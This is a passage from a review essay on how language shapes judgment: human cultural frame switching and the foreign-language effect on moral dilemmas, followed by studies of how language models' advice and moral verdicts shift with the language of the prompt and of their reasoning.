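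More recent work doesn't clearly support even that. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored several models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions in English and Chinese, using statements from debates. GPT's answers differed significantly between the two languages on avoiding uncertainty and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek's on long-term orientation and accepting unequal power. Neither differed significantly on individualism, and most other models showed no significant difference on most dimensions.

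*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested models' knowledge of norms more directly, by having them predict how appropriate people in a named society would find everyday behaviour. With English prompts, the predictions varied too little from one society to another. Prompts in the local languages of 16 societies recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model. But the predictions became only slightly more accurate, with correlations across cultures rising by 0.04 to 0.12.

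### Answering in Korean or as a Korean speaker

Advice about quarrels and awkward conversations is closer to everyday emotion than a survey of values is. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 each on work, friends, relationships and family. They used 13 languages, including English, and eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of Gemma 4 and two of Qwen3.6.

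They mainly compared two ways of getting, say, Korean advice. In *native-language generation*, the model read and answered the question in Korean, then translated its answer into English for analysis. With a *native-speaker persona*, it read and answered the question in English after the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker." Two other conditions help show which step makes the difference. In one, the model answered an English question that the researchers had translated into Korean and back. In the other, it read the question in Korean but answered in English.

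GPT-4o rated how openly each answer expressed emotion. In a separate task, the models chose between three kinds of action: *confrontation* (raising the issue directly with the person or someone in authority), *disengagement* (pausing or avoiding contact) and *redirection* (a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise).

| Condition | Emotional expressiveness, compared with English | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
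|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0 | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Question translated and back, English answer | −0.03 | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Question in the other language, English answer | −0.07 | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Question and answer in the other language | −0.30 | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Native-speaker persona in English | −0.48 | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

The expressiveness figures are in standardised units, similar to *d*. Translating the question back and forth made hardly any difference, so a poor translation of the question can't explain the results. Most of the change in recommended action appeared when the model read the dilemma in another language, even if it answered in English, but most of the change in expressiveness appeared only when it also answered in that language. Some of the change in expressiveness may have come from translating the answer into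 English, which could flatten its tone. Won and Hu had no separate control for that step.

The persona's answers used more positive and friendly words than answers written in the other language, but they addressed the other person's feelings less and gave less practical help with planning what to do. One question came from someone whose boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the complaint wasn't an attack, but when it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

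The persona also failed to reproduce differences between languages. Answers written in Japanese, Korean or Chinese were 0.40 below English in expressiveness, while those in Spanish, Italian or Portuguese were only 0.20 below. When the models instead answered in English as native speakers of those languages, the drops were about the same for both groups, at 0.48 and 0.51. This may be because the models imitated the plainer English of a non-native speaker instead of, for example, Korean ways of discussing a quarrel. Won and Hu didn't test this.

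The averages again hide differences between models. GPT-4o was much less expressive with the persona than in other languages (−0.72 against −0.15), but GPT-5.5 showed the reverse (−0.17 against −0.42), and Claude Opus 4.6 differed little. The effect on actions also varied. Claude recommended confrontation for 38% of the back-translated English questions and 19% of those it handled in other languages. For the largest Gemma model, these figures were 49% and 46%. Ratings by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, matched GPT-4o's on the average direction of the differences in style, so that direction doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

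Some of these results support the switching view. Models recommended confrontation for 23% of questions in Japanese, Korean and Chinese and 34% in German, Dutch and Swedish, the same as in English, as one would expect if they had learned that East Asian cultures tend to handle conflict less directly. When the questions in the three East Asian languages were translated back into English, models recommended confrontation 33% of the time, so the language itself appears to matter. The effect is also larger and was found more recently than most of those in the questionnaire studies, which suggests that ratings of statements may be a poor way to look for it.

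However, if prompting a model in Korean and telling it to act as a Korean speaker activate the same Korean pattern, they should have similar effects. Lu and colleagues seemed to find this kind of similarity for Chinese when they gave GPT the role of a Chinese person. Won and Hu found some agreement between the two methods, as the languages in which the model recommended more confrontation tended to be the same with both. But with a persona, the model recommended confrontation more often overall and expressed emotion differently. The studies' instructions also differed, since "a Chinese person" names a culture and "a native Korean speaker" names a language. Even so, researchers who use a Korean persona instead of testing a model in Korean are likely to measure something else.

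Won and Hu also did not compare the advice with what people would give. They warn that their results describe models, not communities of speakers, and that dilemmas from an English-language forum may carry Western assumptions. A fall in confrontation could reflect Korean norms, an exaggerated stereotype of them, or more cautious assistant behaviour in Korean. To find out, researchers would have to put the same 600 questions to Korean and American respondents. If switching from English to Korean moved the models' answers closer to the Koreans' and further from the Americans', that would show a crossover, which no test of a model's emotions has yet clearly done.

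## How a foreign language changes people's judgments

Using a foreign language may change people's decisions as well as their feelings. This foreign-language effect differs from cultural frame switching. In frame switching, if English makes a Korean student think of American culture, her answers should move towards American ones. The foreign-language effect should occur whatever culture the language belongs to, because it depends only on the language being foreign to the person using it.

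### Risky choices

The first evidence came from a problem about risk, in which a disease will kill 600,000 people without treatment. Medicine A will save 200,000 of them. Medicine B has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people prefer A, but many switch to B if the description says instead that 400,000 people will die with A, which is the same outcome. Psychologists call this the framing effect and regard it as a bias because the wording shouldn't matter.

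In *The Foreign-Language Effect*, Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) gave this problem to 121 native English speakers at American universities who had started learning Japanese at 17 on average. They randomly assigned each student to a language and to one of the two descriptions. In English, 77% chose A when the problem was about lives saved, but only 47% did when it was about lives lost. In Japanese, the description made practically no difference. The framing effect also disappeared when Koreans answered in English and when English speakers studying in Paris answered in French, this time with a problem about saving or losing jobs.

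The framing effect would also disappear if people chose at random. Keysar and colleagues therefore gave the jobs problem in Spanish to 84 English speakers and made the safe option much worse for a third of them, so that it saved only 1,000 of 600,000 jobs while the gamble had a two-in-three chance of saving them all. Only 14% of this group chose the safe option, compared with 75% and 71% for the two original descriptions, so they were clearly reading the numbers. But the better option was easy to spot even for someone who understood the text poorly, so this control doesn't show that participants noticed whether the original problem described jobs as saved or lost. The researchers also asked participants to translate the materials afterwards and excluded anyone who had misunderstood a critical part, which is better evidence that the rest understood the wording.

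Another experiment tested *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than an equal gain. Korean students could accept or reject 18 bets. Each bet had an even chance of winning or losing, and the possible win was always larger than the possible loss. The students accepted 67% of the bets in English and 57% in Korean. Accepting them all would have been profitable on average, so the students made better choices in English. In a further experiment with real money, people also accepted more bets in a foreign language.

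According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, a 2026 overview, the effect tends to be absent when a task is emotionally neutral or mainly numerical. For example, it often doesn't appear when people see only a sum of money and a pie chart of the odds. This fits the idea that a foreign language weakens emotion. However, such a task also contains hardly any language, so changing the language changes little of the task.

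### The footbridge and the switch

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) extended the research to moral dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, a train will kill five people unless a bystander stops it by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice, since one person would die instead of five, but most people refuse.

In the first experiment, 317 people in four countries read the dilemma in either their native language or a foreign one. In the native language 20% would push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign language. The difference varied widely between groups. None of the Koreans would push him in Korean, and 7.5% would in English. Among people learning Hebrew in Israel, the figure rose from 10% to 75%, but that group had only 18 members.

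The second experiment, with 725 students, added the switch dilemma, in which a person can save the five by diverting the train onto another track, where it will kill one man. People find this less upsetting than pushing someone. Using a foreign language raised the share of utilitarian choices in the footbridge dilemma from 18% to 44%, but the share in the switch dilemma was almost the same in the native language (81%) and the foreign one (80%).

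The switch dilemma can also be used to check whether people were guessing, because guesses between two options bring any percentage closer to 50%. To raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, about four in five of the people using a foreign language would have had to guess. The same amount of guessing would have lowered the switch figure from 81% to about 56%. That drop didn't happen, so guessing can't explain the result. Costa and colleagues conclude that the foreign language made the idea of pushing the man less upsetting. They acknowledge, though, that an increase in the switch figure might have been hard to detect, because so many people already chose to divert the train in their native language.

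Like the original Hong Kong picture study, the experiment also assigned whole classes rather than individual students to a condition, which weakens the comparison.

### Testing speakers with opposite native languages

Suppose researchers tested only English speakers who had learned Spanish, and found them more utilitarian in Spanish. Spanish might bring a more collectivist culture to mind, making people more willing to sacrifice one person for the group. The Spanish translation might also make the push sound milder. Either effect would come from Spanish itself, so native Spanish speakers should show it too.

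Costa and colleagues could separate these possibilities because 328 of their participants were native English speakers who had learned Spanish and 397 were native Spanish speakers who had learned English. The table shows how many would push the man.

| | Dilemma in English | Dilemma in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Both groups were more utilitarian in their foreign language. Utilitarian choices averaged about 44% in a foreign language and 19% in a native one, but the averages for English and Spanish were similar, at about 33% and 30%. A cultural frame or a quirk of translation would not explain this pattern, because either would make both groups more utilitarian in the same language.

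Many later studies lack this control, and English is usually the foreign language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a study in which people in Hong Kong were more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine after reading about it in English than in Chinese, apparently because they trusted the English information more. The effect could be due to English being foreign to them, or to what English in particular means in Hong Kong. Testing native English speakers who read about the vaccine in Chinese would help settle the question.

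The control shows that foreignness matters, but it doesn't show which aspect of it matters, because a foreign language is at once less emotional, harder to read and less familiar as a language for moral argument. English and Spanish speakers are also culturally closer than English and Korean speakers, so a cultural frame might have more influence with other language pairs.

### The size of the effect

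*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis of moral judgments discussed here, combining 46 samples with 9,672 participants. The overall effect was *g* = 0.23 (*g* is a measure of effect size much like *d*). It was larger, at 0.32, for *personal* dilemmas like the footbridge, in which someone has to harm another person directly.

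For *impersonal* dilemmas like the switch, Zhu and colleagues report no effect in their summary, but their detailed results show a small one of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.20). It came from studies in which people rated an action on a scale (0.27), while studies in which they chose between two options showed no reliable effect (0.05). The estimate for personal dilemmas may be slightly too high, because the large Spanish–English footbridge result was entered three times, once for all 725 students and once for each native-language group.

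If 20 out of 100 people would push the man in their native language, an effect of 0.23 means that about 28 to 30 would do so in a foreign language, by the usual conversions. With an effect of 0.32, about 31 to 34 would. Most people would therefore give the same answer in both languages, and the 26-point rise in the Spanish–English experiment is much larger than is typical. A study would need about 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23, but many have tested fewer than 200.

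Circi and colleagues (2021) found almost the same overall effect, 0.22, in 38 studies. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021) report in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* that Circi and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how similar the two languages were. The effect was 0.30 for dissimilar pairs such as English and Spanish, but only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, for similar pairs such as English and German.

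Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference between languages from the same family and languages from different ones. The two results are compatible because English and Spanish belong to the same broad family but count as dissimilar in the other analysis. It isn't obvious why similarity should matter. Similar languages are easier to learn, and a Swede may also have heard a lot of English in films and songs. A study by Dylman and Champoux-Larsson fits either explanation, because Swedish speakers showed the effect in French, which they read less well, but not in English or Norwegian.

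Proficiency is a more natural candidate, since a language someone knows well should feel less foreign. In the Spanish–English experiment, utilitarian choices rose by 32 percentage points among students with below-average proficiency and by 20 among the rest. The meta-analysis in *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also found that people who rated their foreign-language reading higher were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. But Circi and colleagues found that proficiency made no difference.

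Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, suggest how these findings might fit together. They reviewed 57 studies and found that the effect on personal dilemmas was consistent at intermediate proficiency but unsystematic at high proficiency. An analysis that looks for a steady decline across all studies could easily miss this pattern. Most studies also rely on people's ratings of their own ability, so a modest person who reads English well may score lower than a confident one who reads it badly.

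Another meta-analysis combined moral and risky choices from 91 experiments with 13,886 participants. In a foreign language, the odds of choosing the utilitarian or less biased option were 1.34 times as high as in the native language. Proficiency, age of learning and whether a dilemma was personal or impersonal did not explain the differences between studies. Those differences were so large that the odds ratio in a similar new experiment could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.29 to 6.11, where 1 means no effect. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to what any particular group of bilinguals will do.

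### Two German–English experiments and the CNI model

Nadarevic and colleagues preregistered two experiments with native German speakers who knew English, and found no overall effect of language in either. They also wanted to know why people answer as they do. Someone who would push the man in the footbridge dilemma may care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. The dilemma alone can't distinguish these motives because all three lead to the same answer.

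The *CNI model* (Gawronski and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by using four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director has a patient, a student, with a highly contagious virus. In one version, the director could give her a medicine that will kill her but protect other people, which breaks a moral norm for a greater benefit. In another, the director could break quarantine to get her life-saving treatment, which follows a norm of helping but puts many others at risk. The other two versions reverse the balance of harms and benefits for each kind of action.

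The model has three parameters:

- *C* is the probability that the consequences decide the answer. If they do, people accept an action only when its benefits exceed its costs.
- *N* is the probability that a moral norm decides it when the consequences do not. People then accept an action only if it follows the norm.
- *I* is the probability that people reject the action when neither consequences nor norms decide, because they prefer to do nothing.

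The probability of accepting the action in a standard dilemma is therefore *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). The first term covers people who decide by consequences. The second covers those who decide by neither consequences nor norms and prefer to act.

In the invented figures below, a group starts with *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6. Each later row changes one parameter. The percentages are the share of people who accept the action.

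| | Breaks a norm, worth the cost | Breaks a norm, not worth the cost | Follows a norm, worth the cost | Follows a norm, not worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 44% | 14% | 79% | 49% |
| More sensitive to consequences (*C* = 0.4) | 52% | 12% | 82% | 42% |
| Less sensitive to norms (*N* = 0.2) | 52% | 22% | 66% | 36% |
| Less inclined to do nothing (*I* = 0.4) | 51% | 21% | 86% | 56% |

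The first column of numbers is for the ordinary footbridge dilemma. All three changes raise these numbers by about the same amount, but their effects differ in the other columns. For instance, only a weaker preference for doing nothing makes people accept more actions in all four versions.

In the first experiment, 64 people, mostly psychology students, each judged 32 dilemmas. They made slightly fewer utilitarian choices in English than in German, and 4% would push the man off the footbridge in English, compared with 17% in German. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second experiment tested 505 people online, with four dilemmas each. Utilitarian choices were slightly more common in English, but again not significantly so. In the footbridge dilemma, 24% would push the man in English and 19% in German. Only a dilemma about torturing a kidnapper to find missing children showed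 a significant difference (72% against 54%), and with a *p*-value of 0.049 and four dilemmas tested, this could easily be chance.

The model results were no more consistent. In the first experiment, people were less sensitive to consequences in English, but the difference wasn't significant. In the second, they were more sensitive to consequences in English, but the model fitted the data poorly. Neither experiment showed a reliable overall difference in sensitivity to norms or in the preference for doing nothing.

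These failures are strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in the Spanish–English experiment, but weaker evidence against a small one. The second experiment tested 505 people, but only 124 of them saw the standard versions of the dilemmas. German and English are also similar languages, and Circi and colleagues found practically no effect for similar pairs. Judging 32 dilemmas in a row may also wear down people's emotional reactions in any language.

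However, language similarity can't explain every failure. When Chan and colleagues gave Chinese–English bilinguals 39 dilemmas, they found the effect only for the footbridge dilemma. Several other studies with large sets of dilemmas have found no overall effect. The effect may therefore come largely from one unusually vivid dilemma.

### Poor comprehension or more careful thought

Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the effect, although it is the simplest explanation and would fit the larger effect among less proficient speakers. The results from the switch dilemma rule out widespread guessing. Some of the students in the Spanish–English experiment also took a three-problem reasoning test that people tend to fail if they go with their first intuition. In a foreign language, 60% solved at least one problem, compared with 47% in their native language. Students who could barely follow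 the text would be unlikely to do better.

The results of the reasoning test could instead mean that people think more carefully in a foreign language. Keysar and colleagues proposed that people rely less on intuition and deliberate more in a foreign language because it is harder to use and more emotionally distant. However, even among participants who solved none of the reasoning problems, utilitarian choices rose by 27 percentage points, about as much as in the whole group.

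Other evidence also counts against this account. Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, cites six large studies by Vives and colleagues on common reasoning errors, such as judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. People made these errors about as often in a foreign language as in their native one. Dias Costa also cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which researchers used various methods to change how people processed a dilemma, with no reliable overall effect on moral choices. So even if a foreign language did make people deliberate more, it wouldn't necessarily make them more utilitarian.

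Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) tested the idea more directly in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*. Participants gave a first answer to each dilemma, rated how right it felt, and then could reconsider. In the first of two preregistered studies, people using a foreign language took longer to decide, felt less sure of their answers and changed them more often. But neither study found that the foreign language made moral choices more utilitarian. Doubt may lead some people to switch from refusing to pushing and others the opposite way, leaving the average unchanged.

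### Weaker emotion

Costa and colleagues favour an explanation based on emotion. There is independent evidence that a second language often produces weaker bodily reactions, and the effect on judgment appears mainly in dilemmas that people find upsetting. Geipel and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015) by measuring people's distress. Using a foreign language reduced distress in both the footbridge and the switch dilemma, but it changed choices only in the footbridge dilemma, and the reduced distress did not account for this change.

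Other results also count against a simple link between emotion and judgment. In one of the same experiments, using a foreign language changed people's judgments of a mild dilemma about a lost wallet, but not of a highly emotional one about a crying baby. Miozzo and colleagues (2020) found that people in Italy made different choices in Italian and in Venetian, a regional language, although their emotional responses to the two languages were similar.

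Emotion could still matter in a way that these distress ratings don't measure. *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* describes an experiment in which Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn recorded skin conductance while people rated selfish and ethical actions. Selfish statements generally produced stronger responses than ethical ones. In a foreign language, arousal was higher overall, but this gap was smaller. The researchers suggest that the stress of using the language masked the emotional signals that normally guide moral judgment. On this account, someone could feel tense while reading the footbridge dilemma in English but not feel the revulsion that would stop them pushing the man.

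### Weaker access to norms

Geipel and colleagues proposed instead that social and moral norms come to mind less readily in a foreign language. Children learn most norms in their native language, so that language may bring them to mind more easily. Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn's participants agreed more with selfish actions in a foreign language. This supports the idea, and is hard to describe as better reasoning. Other studies have found that people judge crimes and everyday offences, such as jumping a queue, less harshly in a foreign language.

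A 2025 study by Hu and Navarrete suggests that people are not simply more lenient in a foreign language. Participants using one found harmful lies more acceptable but well-meant "white" lies less acceptable. This could happen if a foreign language made people less mindful of a norm that condemns harmful lies and encourages white ones. It could also happen if participants were less sure how to rate the lies, because people who are unsure tend to choose the middle of the scale.

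The norm account also predicts that a foreign language leaves people's sensitivity to consequences unchanged. But several studies using the CNI model or a similar method found that people became less sensitive to both consequences and norms. Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, explain how people could still become more utilitarian. Suppose the rule against killing has a strength of 10 in the footbridge dilemma, and the wish to save more lives has a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, they fall to 7.5 and 6. The rule is still stronger, but its lead has shrunk from 2 to 1.5, so a few more people will choose to push.

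For the switch dilemma, Bialek and colleagues assume that the wish to save lives and the rule against killing both start at a strength of 8 and fall to 6 in a foreign language, so choices stay the same. But if the two motives were equally strong, about half the students should divert the train, and 81% of those in the Spanish–English experiment did so in their native language. The wish to save lives must therefore have been stronger in that language. If the foreign language had weakened both motives by the same proportion, the difference between them would have shrunk and fewer students would have diverted the train, which didn't happen. The rule against killing probably weakens more than concern for the consequences does, a pattern that *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* also reports.

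Bialek and colleagues also tested whether the effect requires a language learned in a classroom. They interviewed 103 native speakers of Chagga in Tanzania, who pick up the national language, Swahili, informally. Each heard about a man who had saved five villagers from stampeding wildebeest by sacrificing one. On a 10-point scale, they rated him 1.15 points more moral and about 1 point braver in Swahili than in Chagga. If this is the same effect, a language can produce it without formal lessons, and emotional distance from a classroom language can't be the whole cause.

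There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers expected a larger effect for direct sacrifices than for indirect ones, but the effects were similar. They didn't measure how well people knew Swahili or check the translations independently, and no native speakers of Swahili answered in Chagga. The man may have seemed more moral because of something about Swahili or the Swahili text, rather than because Swahili was a foreign language. Every participant also judged someone who had made the utilitarian choice, so those who heard the story in Swahili may have been more generous rather than more utilitarian. In a study of the Hadza, another Tanzanian people, willingness to sacrifice one person was 6.2 percentage points higher in a foreign language, but the difference was not reliable.

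According to Dias Costa, people give less weight to norms in a foreign language partly because norms are hard to express. It takes little English to say that five deaths are worse than one, but much more to explain why it is wrong to use a person to stop a train. Someone who can't put an objection into words may give it up. This would explain why a foreign language weakens concern for rules more than concern for consequences. If so, people should also give less detailed reasons in a foreign language, even when they make the same choice. That remains to be tested, and most of the experiments recorded only what people chose.

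## Whether models show a foreign-language effect

Researchers who test models' moral judgments in several languages often cite the human foreign-language effect as background, as in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) and *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024). But people learn a foreign language after their native one, whereas a model usually learns all its languages together. If a model makes more utilitarian choices in Chinese than in English, that is evidence of a foreign-language effect only if Chinese is in some way more foreign to the model than English is.

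A model's closest equivalent to a native language is its *dominant* language, the one that makes up most of its training text. Developers often don't publish how much of the text is in each language, and a company's nationality is an unreliable guide. *Histoires Morales* (2025) tested a model from the French company Mistral on everyday moral choices. In 10% of cases, the model chose the moral action in English and the immoral one in French, so English was probably its stronger language.

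### Separating foreignness from the language itself

Costa and colleagues tested native English speakers and native Spanish speakers in both languages. Researchers could similarly test a model trained mainly on English and another trained mainly on Chinese, each in both English and Chinese. The table gives invented percentages of utilitarian choices.

| | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **If foreignness matters** | | |
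| Mainly English-trained model | 40% | 50% |
| Mainly Chinese-trained model | 50% | 40% |
| **If the language's content matters** | | |
| Mainly English-trained model | 40% | 50% |
| Mainly Chinese-trained model | 40% | 50% |

If foreignness matters, each model makes utilitarian choices 40% of the time in its dominant language and 50% of the time in the other. If the language's content matters, meaning its cultural associations and the wording of the translation, both models make utilitarian choices 40% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Chinese.

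Real results may combine an effect of Chinese itself with an effect of foreignness. Let *a* be the change from English to Chinese in the mainly English-trained model, and *b* the same change in the mainly Chinese-trained one. The effect of Chinese is then (*a* + *b*)/2, and the effect of foreignness is (*a* − *b*)/2. If *a* is 10 points and *b* is 0, both effects are 5 points.

Even a clear effect of foreignness could come from guessing, since a model that chose at random in its weaker language would also make the utilitarian choice 50% of the time. The switch dilemma could reveal such guessing in models, as it can in people.

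Two models also differ in size and post-training, so researchers would need several of each kind. Ideally, the models would differ only in their training text, like the 40 small ones that Mukherjee and colleagues trained.

### Moral judgments in English and Chinese

No published test of this kind seems to use the footbridge dilemma, but some studies of other moral judgments are similar. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Thirteen models judged whether the writer was at fault. Most were more lenient when reading and reasoning in Chinese than in English.

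People also judge some offences less harshly in a foreign language, and Li and colleagues point out the similarity. If foreignness were the cause, Chinese companies' models should have been more lenient in English, but grouping the results by company shows that they were harsher. On the Reddit stories, the five Chinese models found the writer at fault in 40% of cases in English and 28% in Chinese, while the eight Western models judged about the same in both languages.

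Two other studies allow a similar comparison. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the Defining Issues Test and cites earlier results for GPT-4. The test asks which considerations matter most in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Higher scores mean more weight on general principles rather than self-interest or convention. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had DeepSeek and four Western models rate how acceptable people's behaviour was in dilemmas involving institutions.

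| Measure | Western models, English | Western models, Chinese | Chinese models, English | Chinese models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer at fault, Reddit stories (Li and colleagues) | 39.2% | 37.0% | 40.1% | 28.4% |
| Writer at fault, Chinese stories (Li and colleagues) | 31.4% | 29.9% | 34.6% | 27.5% |
| Defining Issues Test score (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*) | 55.7 | 49.4 | 35 | 29 |
| Acceptability rating (*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*) | 2.94 | 2.84 | 2.71 | 2.36 |

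On every measure, Western and Chinese models moved in the same direction between English and Chinese. This suggests that something about Chinese, or about the Chinese version of the test, mattered more than foreignness. By the formula above, foreignness made models about 5 percentage points *harsher* on the Reddit stories, but slightly more tolerant in the institutional dilemmas. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found a similar pattern outside moral judgment, with models from both countries more likely to assume Chinese institutions when asked in Chinese.

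The effect of Chinese isn't consistent either, since it made models more lenient towards the writers of the stories but stricter about institutions. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* also found that DeepSeek was stricter than the Western models on institutional dilemmas in Mandarin but more permissive on interpersonal ones. The paper suggests that content moderation in the Mandarin training may be responsible. Two models scored lower on the Defining Issues Test in Chinese, but *EMNLP* (2025), a study of models in the role of teachers, found that many models, particularly Chinese ones, scored higher on moral development in Chinese.

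Li and colleagues may also have hidden an effect of foreignness by telling the model, to make it reason in Chinese, that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Chinese may not be the dominant language of every Chinese model, either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave moral questionnaires in English and Chinese to ten U.S. and ten Chinese models, and concluded that U.S. values persist in the Chinese ones. If those models learned largely from English text, English is hardly a foreign language for them.

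### The language a model reasons in

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In nine of their models, Li and colleagues varied the language of this reasoning separately from the language of the story, so a model might read a story in English and reason about it in Chinese. On the Reddit stories, changing the language of the reasoning altered the share of writers judged at fault by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. The paper's model-by-model figures average about 11 and 7 points instead, but the language of the reasoning still has the larger effect.

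Changing the language of the Reddit stories reversed about as many individual verdicts, but the reversals went in both directions and partly cancelled out.

Some of the explanations refer to culture. In one story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. When everything was in English, a model blamed the woman for imposing an unnecessary restriction. When everything was in Chinese, it defended her and mentioned that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. This looks more like a cultural frame than emotional distance. However, Li and colleagues chose the example because the change was large, and the instruction to be a native speaker may have contributed to that change.

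The models may simply have deliberated less in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. But a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, so the difference in content was smaller than the difference in character count.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found a much larger effect of the language of reasoning. Nine models played a board game in which they advised a fictional country whether to launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt didn't mention morality or casualties. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in, with these launch rates over 30 runs each:

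| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The instruction itself raised the rate from 40% to 93% when everything was in English. Even so, the language of the reasoning clearly mattered more than the language of the prompt. Human experiments have no equivalent control, because someone who reads a dilemma in English may still think about it in Korean.

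This effect is the opposite of what human research would suggest. If a mainly English-trained model drew on norms against killing less readily outside English, it should launch more often in Japanese. But Claude Sonnet used moral terms in 80% of its Japanese answers about this scenario and 43% of its English ones.

Other languages also had no common effect. In the same scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in both French and Portuguese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, which would fit the switching view, though no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so the explanation applies to only some models at best. A model trained mainly on Japanese would be a useful control, because if it also launched less often in Japanese, the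 content of Japanese text would be the more likely cause.

### Tests in more languages

A foreign-language effect should shift a model's judgments in the same direction in each of its weaker languages, which researchers can check by testing enough of those languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with public weights in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers with those of people who speak each language. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

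The models' reasoning differed less across languages than their judgments did. Farid and colleagues examined explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score, and had another model classify the ethical theories behind them. Utilitarian arguments were the most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duties and rules were. This is good evidence that Qwen3.5-27B argues in similar ways across languages, but much weaker evidence about the other 12 models.

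The Hindi exception is contrary to the human effect, if Hindi counts as the most foreign language because the models did worst in it. Dias Costa's account predicts that people will give less detailed reasons in a foreign language and put more weight on consequences. Qwen's Hindi reasoning was shorter, but it put less weight on consequences. A model can argue from duty and still choose to sacrifice one person, so we can't tell from the arguments how often Qwen made the utilitarian choice.

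In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. Their dataset, MultiTP, describes a self-driving car with failed brakes that must hit one of two groups. The groups may differ in number, age, gender, fitness, social status or species. The researchers compared the models' choices with over 40 million human judgments from an earlier online experiment. Few models matched people's preferences well, but the models did about as well in minor languages as in major ones.

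A model could match speakers' preferences about equally well across languages and still show a foreign-language effect. If Swahili speakers cared more about saving the larger group than English speakers did, a model could match both equally well while making more utilitarian choices in Swahili. Comparing how often each model saves the larger group in each language would be more informative. Even that comparison would be closer to the switch dilemma than to the footbridge dilemma, because the car hits someone either way and nobody has to be pushed. In people, the foreign-language effect on such choices is small or absent.

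In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models a 36-item questionnaire in eight languages about care, equality, loyalty and other moral values, and found that answers differed considerably between languages. But the questionnaire doesn't make models choose between values, so the answers wouldn't show whether a model would sacrifice one person to save several.

### Misunderstanding, translation and refusals

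Poor comprehension probably explains some of the results, particularly the low agreement in Hindi. It is less likely to explain the leniency that Li and colleagues found, because guessing would move the share of writers blamed toward 50%, and most models blamed fewer than 50% in English and even fewer in Chinese. For example, Kimi K2 went from 30% to 15% on the Reddit stories. Nemotron is an exception, and its rise from 18% to 32% on the Chinese stories could come partly from guessing.

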